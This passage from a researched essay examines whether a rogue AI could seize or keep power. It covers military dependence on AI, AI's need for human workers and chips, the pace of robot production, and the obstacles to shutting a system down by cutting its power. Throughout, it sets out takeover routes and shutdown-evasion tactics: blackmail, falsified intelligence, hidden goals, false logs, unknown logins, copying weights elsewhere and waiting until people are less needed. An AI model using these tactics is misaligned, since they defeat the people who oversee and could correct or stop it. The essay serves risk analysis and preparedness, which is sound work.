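An AI would therefore have to wait until the military replaced this equipment with machines that it could command. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) thinks that would take a long time. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, the Defense Department used eight-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019, and the Army needed twelve years to introduce a new fitness test. Steckler also notes that small drones can't carry enough computing power for the best models, and that the best object-recognition software that does fit performs about 30 per cent worse than the laboratory versions. An AI could try to steer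 such drones from a data centre, but it would need a radio link, and jamming in Ukraine is so effective that many pilots there now control their drones through fibre-optic cables.

To get its own weapons, the AI could use autonomous factories, take over existing ones or persuade people to make the weapons for it. Even governments find it hard to make weapons without imported parts and materials. Ukraine has tried for years to make drones without Chinese parts and still hasn't fully succeeded, and the United States has no quick replacement for imported rare earths, batteries and older kinds of chip. An AI would face the same shortages while trying to keep its purpose secret. An army with working offline weapons could attack the factories as soon as it discovered what they were for.

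In *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, the physicist and science fiction writer Kaveh (2026) makes a similar complaint about predictions of human extinction. Kaveh says the people who make them treat the world like a chessboard, on which the stronger player is sure to win even if nobody can say how. Moving materials around the world takes time however clever the planner is, and a large operation is hard to prepare unnoticed.

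The remaining possibility is to make the armed forces stand down. An AI might threaten, blackmail or persuade political and military leaders to give the order, or it might make fighting back seem too risky by gaining control of something as dangerous as the nuclear arsenal. Steckler points out that subordinates would also have to comply with an order to stand down. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, describes how soldiers can question an order that doesn't fit what they see, carry it out slowly, or refuse it if it is plainly unlawful. One forged message from a general would probably not be enough. But offline equipment gives the least protection here, because a government whose tanks all still work might give way to save a city's hospitals or water supply.

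Steckler accepts that an AI might overcome any one of these obstacles, but argues that it would have to overcome many, which is much less likely than overcoming one. If a takeover needs five independent steps, each with an even chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is about 3 per cent.

The steps are probably not independent, though, because a very capable AI would be good at all of them. Suppose there is an even chance that the AI is extremely capable, and that each step has a 90 per cent chance of success if it is and a 10 per cent chance if it is not. Any single step still has an even chance overall, but the chance that all five succeed rises to nearly 30 per cent. The AI may also have several routes to power, and it needs only one of them to work. Steckler's point about compounding is therefore strongest for systems somewhat better than today's. It is weaker against Cold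 Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an older essay about much more advanced AI. That essay holds that such systems could kill, enslave or contain everyone if someone or something pointed them towards that goal.

### How far will armed forces depend on AI?

Most of Steckler's evidence concerns armed forces in which people still do the work, whereas Cotra's sequence assumes that AI does most of it by the last step. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she explains that people will need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Eventually every country's military would depend wholly on AI for protection against other countries' AI-run militaries. If the American and Chinese systems were both misaligned, they might cooperate against both governments, and they would not have to defeat either army because they would already be running both. Steckler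 writes that Ryan Greenblatt, Carl Shulman and others have also set out versions of the takeover story.

The disagreement is mainly about whether soldiers can still fight without AI. If they can, a rogue system has to overcome them, but otherwise it may only have to stop following orders.

Torges, writing for the research organisation Forethought, describes how AI could replace the people in a military who might refuse orders, one layer at a time. The US Air Force is developing drones that follow a crewed aircraft, in place of human wingmen who could have questioned an order. A lead drone could then direct the others, and a further system could direct several lead drones, until one person or program commanded a force in which nobody could refuse an order. Torges expects military rivalry to push countries in this direction even if they see the danger, because a country that kept people in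 the chain of command might lose to one that had removed them.

Torges also suggests safeguards borrowed from how countries handle nuclear weapons: authenticating orders, limiting how much of the force any one system can command, and requiring more than one party to agree before the force acts. Commanders have good reason to adopt the first two, which protect their own control, but they often resist the third because it restricts them. Limiting how much each system commands is probably the most useful safeguard against a misaligned AI, since most of the force would remain outside that AI's command. This limit would help much less if every unit used copies of the same model.

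Wartime use in 2026 shows how quickly some kinds of dependence can grow. According to an official Steckler cites, image-recognition software raised the number of targets the US military could process in a day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and adding Claude raised it to 5,000. Giving each of those 5,000 targets ten minutes of one person's attention would take about 104 people working eight-hour shifts. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that an operator who has to approve a thousand recommendations a day is only rubber-stamping them.

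People can keep the final decision and still lose much of their influence over it. INSS's *Losing the Loop* describes how an AI system that selects, ranks and frames information partly determines what a commander decides. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) illustrates the problem with a September 2026 CNN report that the US military dealt with false AI intelligence about a Chinese ship during its war with Iran. Biddle's (2026) headline on the danger is *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*. Nothing suggests that the AI in this case had aims of its own, but a misaligned system in the same position could exploit the same trust in AI intelligence.

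An AI can influence the information a headquarters receives without any robots, and it can do so years before autonomous weapons reach the front. Steckler expects software to be easier to build and spread than drones. He also thinks a total war with a country like China would remove most of the barriers to military AI, though some technical and industrial ones would remain. A system that falsified reports might start a battle or conceal a threat, but to govern, it would need soldiers to keep obeying it after they had begun to compare its reports with what they could see for themselves.

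Testing might not reveal the danger before a military came to rely on such a system. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, which is mainly about people who use AI to seize power, notes that researchers have built demonstration models that hide their goals until they can act on them. It warns that secret loyalties could be very hard to find, especially if the developer's technology is far ahead of the inspectors'.

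Governments would also be watching the company itself. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, Torges (2026) estimates the chance that a very small group of people ends up controlling the future, assuming superintelligence arrives this century and alignment works. He puts only about 8 per cent on routes led by the head of an AI company, mainly because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. An AI that secretly controlled the company would face the same government, but it might arouse less suspicion than an ambitious chief executive, as long as the company's products seemed to do what customers wanted.

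Cotra expects agents to be capable of gaining a hidden foothold within months, while Steckler describes military changes that take years or decades. A rogue group would have to stay hidden until then, and Steckler expects the world to become more alert to AI risks in the meantime. Cotra thinks the interval could be short, because AI systems are doing more and more of the research that produces their successors. Faster research would not by itself retrain 2 million troops or replace their equipment, but it could produce software so good that the troops stopped practising without it. Armed forces could find out how dependent they had become by holding regular exercises with their AI systems switched off.

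## Could an AI keep itself running without people?

Today's AI systems could not run for long without people, who fuel the power stations, repair the grid and make the chips. An AI that killed or drove away these workers would soon lose its electricity, and later its hardware. It might avoid this by keeping people at work, waiting for companies to automate their jobs, or having robots do the work. Researchers' estimates of when robots could do all of this work range from less than ten years to never.

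### The dependence argument

Yudkowsky has compared losing a conflict with a far more intelligent system to everybody on Earth falling over dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a research group, answers that the AI wouldn't survive either, because there would be no crews to run the grid and no engineers who know how to make advanced chips. An AI with long-term goals would therefore have a strong reason to avoid killing everyone.

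An AI could wait until after a takeover to learn the jobs it couldn't yet do, but its survival would then depend on skills it had never tried. If it practised first, it would risk being detected. People may struggle to tell whether a very intelligent system is lying about its aims, but they would much more easily notice it making semiconductors or running its own grid. AI Impacts accepts that an AI without long-term goals might not care about its own survival. Such an AI would also have less reason to seize the world's resources.

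AI's dependence on people is a stronger argument against extinction than against takeover. On Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. AI systems would need to reach that point before they could kill everyone without endangering themselves. They might rule the world much earlier, while people still did the physical work.

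### How long would the power last?

Electricity would probably fail first. Gas-fired power stations burn fuel as it arrives by pipeline. Coal-fired stations usually keep several weeks' supply, but people drive the machines that move it. A nuclear reactor can go 18 months or more between refuellings, but its safety systems shut it down when they detect a serious fault, and trained staff have to restart it. Dams, wind turbines and solar panels need no fuel, but they still break down.

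Software already does much of the second-by-second balancing of a grid, and grid companies use machine learning to forecast demand and wind and solar output. But people still clear fallen trees, replace damaged equipment and restore power after a blackout. Without them, ordinary storms and faults would disable one line after another, and most large grids would probably collapse within days or weeks.

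The transformers that change the voltage between power lines and users can work for decades, so the grid wouldn't fail immediately without new ones. But manufacturers build the largest to order, and buyers commonly wait two years or more. A cooling failure leaves much less time, because if the pumps in a data centre stop, the chips have to shut down within minutes to avoid damage. Even when the pumps have power, someone has to mend leaks, change filters and replace worn parts.

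A small AI could keep running after the grid failed. A server with eight chips, enough for one copy of Kimi K3, might draw 15 kilowatts. At an average of 40 watts per square metre, it would need 375 square metres of solar panels, slightly less than a basketball court, and the batteries of three or four electric cars to get through a long night. The New Carlisle campus would need about 31 square kilometres of panels. An AI could therefore survive for a while on a setup as small as the single server, but could not use it to run an industrial civilisation or train a much stronger successor.

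### How fast would the chips fail?

AI Impacts estimates that GPUs last about five to seven years. Shorter estimates often refer to how long a chip stays profitable. Fortune (2026) cites an analysis in which an Nvidia H100 earned $36,000 in its second year but lost more than $4,400 in its fourth, because newer chips did much more computing with the same electricity. The old chip still worked, so an AI that couldn't get new chips would have no reason to discard it.

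The rate at which GPUs physically fail varies a lot. SpaceDaily reports that a Meta study found an annual failure rate of 9 per cent while training its Llama model. *SSH-Net* (2026) uses data on 19,319 GPUs from the American supercomputer Titan, and 4,220 of them (22 per cent) developed one of two serious faults. Titan ran for nearly seven years, and staff often replaced GPUs with these faults, according to *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023). If every GPU had served for the whole period, the fault rate would be about 3.5 per cent a year.

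If a fixed share f of the working chips fails each year and nobody replaces them, the share still working after t years is (1 − f)^t. The last row of the table is a deliberately pessimistic case.

| Yearly failure rate | Left after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% (Titan) | 96.5% | 90% | 84% | 70% |
| 9% (Meta) | 91% | 75% | 62% | 39% |
| 20% | 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% |

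The grid would collapse long before most chips wore out. At Meta's failure rate, the world's 15.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would fall to about 9.8 million after five years and to 1 per cent of the original number after 49 years.

However, a fleet loses usable servers faster than it loses chips. If a copy of a model needs all eight chips in its server, the chance that they all survive is 47 per cent after one year, 10 per cent after three and 2 per cent after five. An AI could recover some of that loss by linking healthy chips in different servers, but moving chips between servers would require physical work.

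Training is even more vulnerable to hardware failures, because one faulty chip can interrupt the whole job. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure roughly every 30 minutes. Operators keep spare machines for this reason. Cui (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, calculated that large systems would need 5 to 20 per cent more capacity than the work requires.

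The real failure rate would not stay constant, because old chips may fail faster. Some failures also clear after a restart. The blogger Sean Goedecke has collected signs that chips can last a long time. Google says that some of its eight-year-old AI chips are still in full use, and the head of Amazon's cloud business claimed in February 2026 that Amazon had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia began making in 2020. But those chips had reliable cooling and technicians to maintain them. Without people, an AI would have to handle the cooling and maintenance itself.

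### Making new chips

Replacing worn-out chips is much harder than keeping old ones running. *The Silicon Leash*, a personal blog essay by dnhkng, says a leading chip factory takes three to five years to build and costs $20 billion to $40 billion. Such a factory also needs lithography machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and it relies on more than 5,000 suppliers.

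Even intact factories might be useless without their staff. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down.

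Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI systems on much of that knowledge by then, because automating the work is profitable. She adds that the systems may also learn well enough to start from textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. An AI could also use simpler methods. Electron beams can draw finer patterns than ASML's machines, but so slowly that chipmakers seldom use them for mass production. An AI that didn't have to compete on price could run a huge number of slow machines if it had robots to build and repair them.

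The interviewer, Clara Collier, points out that chips need ores, chemicals, transport and thousands of other products, and that nobody has much incentive to train a specialised AI for many of these. Neither answer fully solves this problem. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to fill such gaps. She guesses that the current AI population depends on the work of tens of millions of people.

### Keeping people at work

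An AI wouldn't have to replace those people if they kept coming to work. Most would need no bribe or threat, because power-station staff and truck drivers already work for wages and might never learn who was really giving the orders. But the AI would need the ordinary economy to keep paying nearly all of them. Ten billion stolen dollars would pay 200,000 people $50,000 each for a year, and that is less than 1 per cent of a workforce of 30 million.

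Coercion has the same problem of scale. AI Impacts points out that people with the relevant skills live all over the world, so controlling all of them would be much harder than persuading a small, hand-picked group. Cotra asks whether an AI could manage with millions of robots and a thousand unskilled people who wore cameras and earpieces and followed its instructions. Lee thinks this kind of arrangement could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, but that it would take tens of millions of people, because someone has to be on site when, for example, machinery jams at a mine in Chile that the AI depends on. He also hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

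Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, thinks AI could make untrained workers much more useful. In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he describes a worker wearing a smartphone on a headset so that an AI can see the job and explain each movement. Billions of people already own smartphones, so this could begin before anyone had built many robots. It would also make particular experts easier to replace, which would give them less power to obstruct the AI by refusing to work.

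### Letting companies automate the work

Companies may end AI's dependence on people themselves. Cotra expects AI firms, chip factories and their suppliers to automate as soon as they can, because automation would let them expand faster and more cheaply. She doubts that regulation, company culture or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years once the technology was good enough.

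Lee is less sure that further automation would be profitable. He says chipmakers have probably automated most of their routine tasks already, and paying fewer technicians would not necessarily make a factory much faster. He expects simple machines to do 95 to 99 per cent of most jobs and people to do the rest. This could last a long time, and it would leave AI dependent on people even in a highly automated economy.

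A hidden, misaligned AI could exploit automation without stealing any factories. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Shulman tells Patel that AIs that had secretly taken over the servers they ran on could keep doing good work. People would go on building chip factories, computers and robots for them, believing that alignment had succeeded. This would work only if nobody discovered the intrusion during the years of construction.

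### What robots could do in 2026

Robotics is still a long way from what Shulman describes. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), an Epoch AI report, estimates that factories made about 570,000 robotic arms in 2025 but only 16,000 humanoids (robots with roughly human bodies). Humanoid output had been doubling every six months, but from almost nothing. Most buyers wanted humanoids for research or marketing, because the robots could do little useful work.

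Cotra thinks the robots' main weakness is their software. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, agrees in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He points out that operators have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the 1940s, so machines with competent control can do skilled work. AI-controlled robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Lee puts more weight on the limits of robots' bodies. Human hands have many touch sensors, and human bodies work for decades and heal their own cuts, while a robot with a worn elbow motor has to be repaired.

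A robot's lifespan matters as much as the rate of production. Suppose factories produce 2 million capable robots a year. If each lasts a week, only about 38,000 will be working at any one time, compared with 10 million if each lasts five years. Working around the clock, those 10 million could put in as many hours as 42 million people on 40-hour weeks. That is about the scale of Cotra's guess, although the robots would also need the right skills and need to be in the right places.

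Denain and Rivière think production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030 if demand surges at the end of 2027, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. New factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually more than two years in the West. The parts in shortest supply are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into a slow, strong movement at the joint. Current world production of these gears would support only about 500,000 humanoids a year. The forecasts assume human engineers and factory workers, and mostly leave out robots that help build other robots.

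### How fast could robots build more robots?

Shulman's account starts where that forecast stops, with AI that already matches or surpasses the best human researchers. In his scenario, the car industry would switch to making robots, much as the United States converted its factories in the Second World War. The industry makes more than 60 million cars a year. If each car weighs 1.5 tonnes, the same mass of material would make a billion robots weighing 90 kilograms each. People guided by AI would do the manual work until there were enough robots to take over.

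Shulman then estimates how quickly the robots and their factories could double in number. Companies normally spread the cost of a factory over about ten years. An industry that doubles in one year has to recover most of that cost in the first year, which raises the factory cost per robot about tenfold. He expects mass production, better designs and not having to pay wages to cancel out that increase. He concludes that the first doublings would take less than a year and later ones a few months.

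Binder reaches a similar figure without assuming superintelligence or new technology. He uses official US tables for 2017, which show what each of 402 industries buys from the others, to calculate how fast the system could grow if machines did all the work and all output were reinvested. Output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. If people consumed half the output, doubling would take 20 months.

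| Estimate | What doubles | Doubling time | Time for ten doublings | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denain and Rivière, recent trend | Yearly output of humanoids | 6 months | 5 years | Growth from a tiny base continues |
| Denain and Rivière, surge in demand | Yearly output of arms, drones and wheeled robots | 10–16 months | 8–13 years | People run the factories |
| Binder | A fully automated economy | About 1 year, or under 2 with delays | 10 to 20 years | AI can do all the work that people do |
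| Shulman | Robots and the factories that make them | Under 1 year, then months | Under 10 years | AI far better than people directs everything |

Ten doublings would turn a million robots into a billion. Building the first million capable robots might take longer than the table suggests, because the fast estimates apply to an economy that has already automated its work. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. Power stations would therefore be harder for an AI to multiply quickly than robots.

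One objection is that complex things reproduce slowly. Bacteria can double in an hour, but people take decades to grow up. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman answers that scarce food and long childhoods explain much of this. Farm chickens with unlimited feed grow enormous in six weeks, and a trained AI can be copied onto a new computer as a file. The chicken comparison is weaker, because farmers bring chickens their feed, while an automated economy would have to mine and deliver its own raw materials.

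Economists who have examined the general idea take it seriously. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) finds that fully automating production would greatly raise growth in a wide range of models. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) considers nine counterarguments and concludes that most are unlikely to be decisive, but warns against high confidence because regulation and physical bottlenecks could still slow growth. An introductory note to *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), a podcast interview with Binder, praises Binder's work but objects that it shows an industrial explosion is possible and includes very little about how likely it is.

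That criticism is fair, since Binder's calculation begins after the hardest step. He does answer the worry that a few jobs will be hard to automate. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. But the last 5 per cent would matter a great deal to an AI that wanted to get rid of people, because an economy 20 times larger than today's could still stop if everyone died.

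### Would dependence make an AI wait?

An AI that wanted to take over, but understood that it still depended on people, would have reason to cooperate while they built what it needed. Suppose a takeover would have a 10 per cent chance of success today and a 60 per cent chance in five years, when robots do more of the work. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the AI gets nothing if it fails or if people replace it first. Waiting is then the better choice if the AI has more than a one-in-six chance of lasting the five years, which means a risk of replacement below about 30 per cent a year.

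Few models in 2026 could expect to last until AI can keep itself running without people. A model would have reason to wait until then only if it expected its successors to share its aims or had hidden a copy of itself somewhere safe. Otherwise, its dependence on people would make an early takeover less likely, but it would still face the pressure to act early that Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

Others think people are less necessary than they seem from the supply chain. A commenter on AI Impacts' essay complains that it lists an AI's difficulties without seriously trying to solve them as the AI would, and so misses obvious ways to reduce them. Cotra thinks a superintelligence might skip humanoid robots and develop tiny machines, perhaps partly biological, that copy themselves. Lee accepts that clever enough AIs would probably find a way to live without people, but thinks it could take a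 new kind of technology and decades of work.

Cotra says a self-sufficient AI population is possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His middle estimate is 50 years, with a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens. They largely agree on what evidence would change their minds: better robot hands, rising production, and machines that are cheap to buy and easy to repair. Lee would pay particular attention to humanoids, because specialised robots could become widespread and still need people beside them.

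Cotra also wants researchers to map the whole AI supply chain and track each year how many people it needs. A fall from tens of millions to one million would still leave an AI dependent on a workforce too large to hide or hold captive. If the number fell to a few thousand, the AI might need only a small group of coerced workers or willing helpers.

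## Could people stop it by cutting the power?

Cutting the power would stop an AI system if people knew which building it was running in, could also cut its backup supply, and acted before the system copied itself elsewhere. U.S. officials have no quick legal way to order such a cut. A power cut is also least likely to reach copies hidden on scattered servers or running abroad, which are the hardest to stop by other means.

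### Six steps from monitoring to disconnection

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, is the most detailed study of this question. It describes six steps people could take against an AI system that had escaped its operator's control.

| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the system | Developer, or the company using the model | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
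| 2. Disconnect it from networks and cancel its login details | Developer and cloud provider | The AI has accounts that no person knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the building | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, can't be reached or has lost control of its own systems, and a court order takes time |
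| 5. Force other companies to cut the network links | Internet carriers, internet exchanges and the owner of a shared data centre | Many private companies have to act, one missed link is a problem, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
| 6. Disconnect the building from the grid | Electricity utility, grid operator and government | Backup power keeps the building running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

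Cutting the power comes last because it is the least precise and most expensive step. Suppose a rogue agent is using 32 chips, which draw about 60 kilowatts, in a shared 20-megawatt building. Disconnecting the building would turn off more than 300 times as much equipment as necessary.

People would need the sixth step only if the earlier ones had failed. Colgan and colleagues give four ways they could fail: the developer is unwilling to act, it is unable to act, the AI is using the developer's monitoring and login details against it, or people can't agree quickly enough that the system is out of control. All four are very unlikely to happen together by chance, but an AI with a reason to avoid shutdown could cause them deliberately by deceiving or threatening the people who would order it.

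### An agent on rented machines

Colgan and colleagues illustrate this with a moderately capable system on machines that people can identify. A mid-sized company licenses a leading model and trains it further for commercial cyber operations. It runs the resulting agent on leased capacity in a colocation data centre, a building whose owner provides space, power and cooling to many companies. The licence from the model's developer restricts what the company may build and sell, but gives the developer no control over the modified agent or its hardware, so the developer can't shut the agent down and step 3 fails.

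Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new logins under the company's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list to cancel, and step 2 fails. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than defenders do. It gives the company false logs, so the company's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

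The data centre's owner could still switch off the right servers within minutes if it believed the accusation. But the owner would see a customer with a valid contract and clean records, and might fear a lawsuit if the accusation were wrong.

Each part of this story has some precedent. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face disguised their commands, and Claude Opus 5 used login details meant for another purpose. But no known agent has done all of these things together for weeks. The false logs would also have to match records that the agent might not control, such as internet carriers' records of traffic leaving the building.

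### Backup power

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways a shutdown order could fail, including the difficulty of finding the agent's machines, legal and institutional uncertainties, and backup power. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. A data centre with backup power typically runs on batteries for a few minutes while its diesel generators start.

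The generators can't run a large site for long without deliveries. A litre of diesel yields about 4 kilowatt-hours of electricity, so a 100-megawatt data centre would burn about 600,000 litres a day, or roughly 20 tanker loads. Police could stop the tankers, but an eight-chip server running one copy of Kimi K3 would need only about 90 litres a day. If someone rewired the building to power only that server, the diesel would go bad before the server used as much as the whole site burns in a day.

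Some data centres don't depend on the grid. Mondaq's *From Rejection to National Rulemaking* describes arrangements in which a developer builds or contracts for a power station at or next to its site. Disconnecting the grid would leave that power station running. If it burned gas, officials would have to close the pipeline as well, which could involve a different company and a different regulator.

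Backup equipment is not always reliable, though. Malik (2026) reports in *AI's Volatile Power Demand Is Damaging Its Own Data Centers* that rapid swings in AI sites' power use are causing batteries, generators and cooling systems to malfunction or wear out. A power cut might therefore work better than a site's design suggests, but a shutdown plan shouldn't depend on the generators failing.

### Who could order a power cut?

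Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut an AI's power quickly. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) explains that the law wasn't written for cases where a factory or data centre must be disconnected urgently because it is harming people thousands of miles away. Officials might eventually get a court order, but by then the AI could have copied itself to another site.

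The federal government has emergency powers over the grid and uses them. In 2025, the Energy Department ordered a Michigan utility to keep open a power station it had planned to retire, according to *The President and the Power Grid*. During heat waves in 2026, the department let grid operators make data centres switch to their own generators to prevent blackouts. It gave PJM Interconnection this permission six times between May and July (Spotlight PA, 2026). The 2026 orders take data centres off the grid but leave their computers running, so they would not stop a rogue agent.

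That essay describes a wider shift of authority over the grid from expert agencies to the president. In an emergency, a president might stretch that authority and let the courts decide later whether the order was legal. Colgan and colleagues accept that officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles if civilisation were at stake. The law matters more in cases like the rented machines, where the danger is serious but a judge, a utility's lawyers and the data centre's owner could all reasonably ask for more evidence.

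How long people have to cut the power depends partly on the speed of the agent's internet connection. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, and an agent with a fast connection could copy a file that size out of the building long before a court met.

| Speed of the outgoing connection | Time to copy the weights |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 21 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 3.5 hours |
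| 100 megabits a second | 35 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 14 days |

The agent would also need access to its own weights and a destination with enough suitable chips. A data centre could gain time by limiting how much data each customer's machines can send out, although the agent might get around the limit by sending the weights in pieces through several accounts. Colgan and colleagues concede that cutting the power is unlikely to work against a system that can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown.

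### Where a power cut would help

An operator that knows where a rogue system is running and wants to stop it will rarely need to cut the building's power. The operator can close the agent's sessions, cancel its login details or turn off particular servers. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes an existing Salesforce product that can halt a single request, one agent or a whole company account, and can block the login details the agent needs. If the agent had locked staff out of the software, technicians could still disconnect the racks by hand, and other customers might hardly notice.

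A power cut would be most useful at a known site whose operator refused to act or had been deceived by the AI's false records. Even there, Colgan and colleagues call disconnection from the grid "at best a weak backstop" and think the realistic route is through the courts. With a court order, officials could enter the building and switch off the right servers, which would be faster than waiting for the generators to run out of fuel and would do much less damage. Disconnecting the site from the grid would make more sense if nobody could safely enter or tell which servers the AI was using.

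How much cutting the power would harm other people would depend on what else shared the supply. A colocation building might also house a hospital's records system or a bank's payment service. A hospital with its own generators could keep its lights on but still lose access to records stored there. If the utility had to disconnect a local substation, nearby homes and businesses could lose power too, and most of them would have much less backup than the data centre.

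A very large AI campus usually has its own substation, so a utility could probably disconnect it without cutting off its neighbours. But electricity supply and demand have to match from moment to moment. The campus at New Carlisle can draw about 1,240 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and suddenly removing that much demand could disturb the grid. Waters (2026) warns in *How AI's Demand for Electricity Challenges the Bulk Power System* that AI computing equipment makes it harder to keep the grid reliable. Reducing the load gradually would be safer for other customers, but would give an agent watching the power supply more time to react.

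Cutting the power would also harm people who depended on the model. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that AI is rapidly becoming integral to how US critical infrastructure works, and that adoption is outpacing safeguards. If a water company or a hospital relied on a model, switching off the model could interrupt its services even if it still had electricity. Officials would then have a reason to delay, especially if they weren't sure the AI was dangerous.

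### Copies in unknown places

Cutting the power is of little use against copies whose location nobody knows, and they could be in any of a large number of ordinary server rooms. Even if American officials know where a copy is, they can't order a utility in another country to disconnect it. They would need help from that country's government, which might doubt the evidence or want the system for its own use.

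Michael Vermeer, of the research organisation RAND, considers three much more extreme ways to counter a rogue AI that has spread around the world: a nuclear explosion high above the Earth, whose electromagnetic pulse could damage electronics over a wide area; a global internet shutdown; and specialised AI tools to fight the rogue system. The pulse would also damage power grids that hospitals and water pumps need. Shutting down the internet would separate the AI's copies but leave each one running, and it would disrupt the communications people need to find them.

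People would not need to find every copy of the AI if chips stopped working by default. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would need valid authorisation to operate, Axios reports. A stolen chip in an unknown building would stop once its authorisation ran out. The think tank says versions of the technology exist but need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. It also says countries would have to agree to build the technology into every cutting-edge chip. Millions of chips already in use don't have it.

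*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a training exercise in Washington that illustrates how people could cut the power too late. The scenario came from *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast of very rapid AI progress, and the players included well-known AI thinkers and former government officials. The AI went rogue so conspicuously that the players agreed to unplug all the servers internationally. That took them a few months, and by then a very intelligent AI was hiding on a few computers. The players largely agreed that it would find a way to expand its power again.

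The exercise illustrates how long international agreement could take, but it is weaker evidence about whether a hidden AI would win. Nobody simulated the copy's next moves in detail, and the players were judging a superintelligence far more capable than any system available in 2026. An AI running on a few hidden computers would be in a weak position if the world's data centres stayed off. It would have to persuade someone to help it, steal chips or wait for people to turn the servers back on.

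### Using energy as a lever before an emergency

The case for using control of the power supply to make AI safer is stronger before a crisis than during one. A model can be copied in minutes, but a data centre that uses hundreds of megawatts needs land, transformers, cooling, permits and a grid connection. Such sites are few, take years to build and are visible in satellite images. As a condition of grid connection, governments could require owners to disclose what the sites will run, who will use them and how to shut them down.

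Local governments already have considerable power over construction. Most cancelled data centre projects are cancelled because they can't get a permit from a municipality, county or state, according to Heatmap data. IFP's *Speed for Security Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026) proposes a national policy linking faster grid connections to security standards. That might be easier to pass than a ban, because companies would get something they want in return.

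Utilities can also set conditions on electricity use that apply after a site opens. Hydro-Québec, a Canadian utility, can order cryptocurrency miners on a special tariff to cut their demand to 5 per cent of its recent peak with two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. Google has agreed with American utilities to reduce its data centres' demand by up to a gigawatt when the grid is under strain. These arrangements are meant to protect the electricity supply, but similar agreements for AI could specify in advance which computing jobs are safe to interrupt and which serve hospitals or emergency services.

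Cutting the power would work better against a secret attempt to train a stronger successor, which would need large sites, than against a copy of the AI already running on a single server. Companies could avoid energy rules by building their own power stations, splitting a project among smaller sites or moving abroad. But the rules would still give officials a map of the largest sites and a tested way to shut them down, and they would need both in an emergency.

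### Plans and laws for an emergency

Governments were poorly prepared for such an emergency in 2025, according to another RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). The study found no agreement on the best warning signs and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. It warned that containment might fail if an AI gained significant control over resources before anyone detected the danger. It recommended that governments agree on a definition of loss of control and track compute, and that developers practise emergency procedures regularly. RAND also runs exercises in which participants act as senior US national security officials and recommend a response to an AI crisis.

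People also have to decide how to divide their effort between stopping a rogue AI and surviving one. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible. For the impossible cases, Gruetzemacher recommends investing immediately in resilience, to limit what an AI could attack. For example, a water company that could run its pumps by hand would be less vulnerable to a rogue AI, and less harmed if people had to switch off the AI it used.

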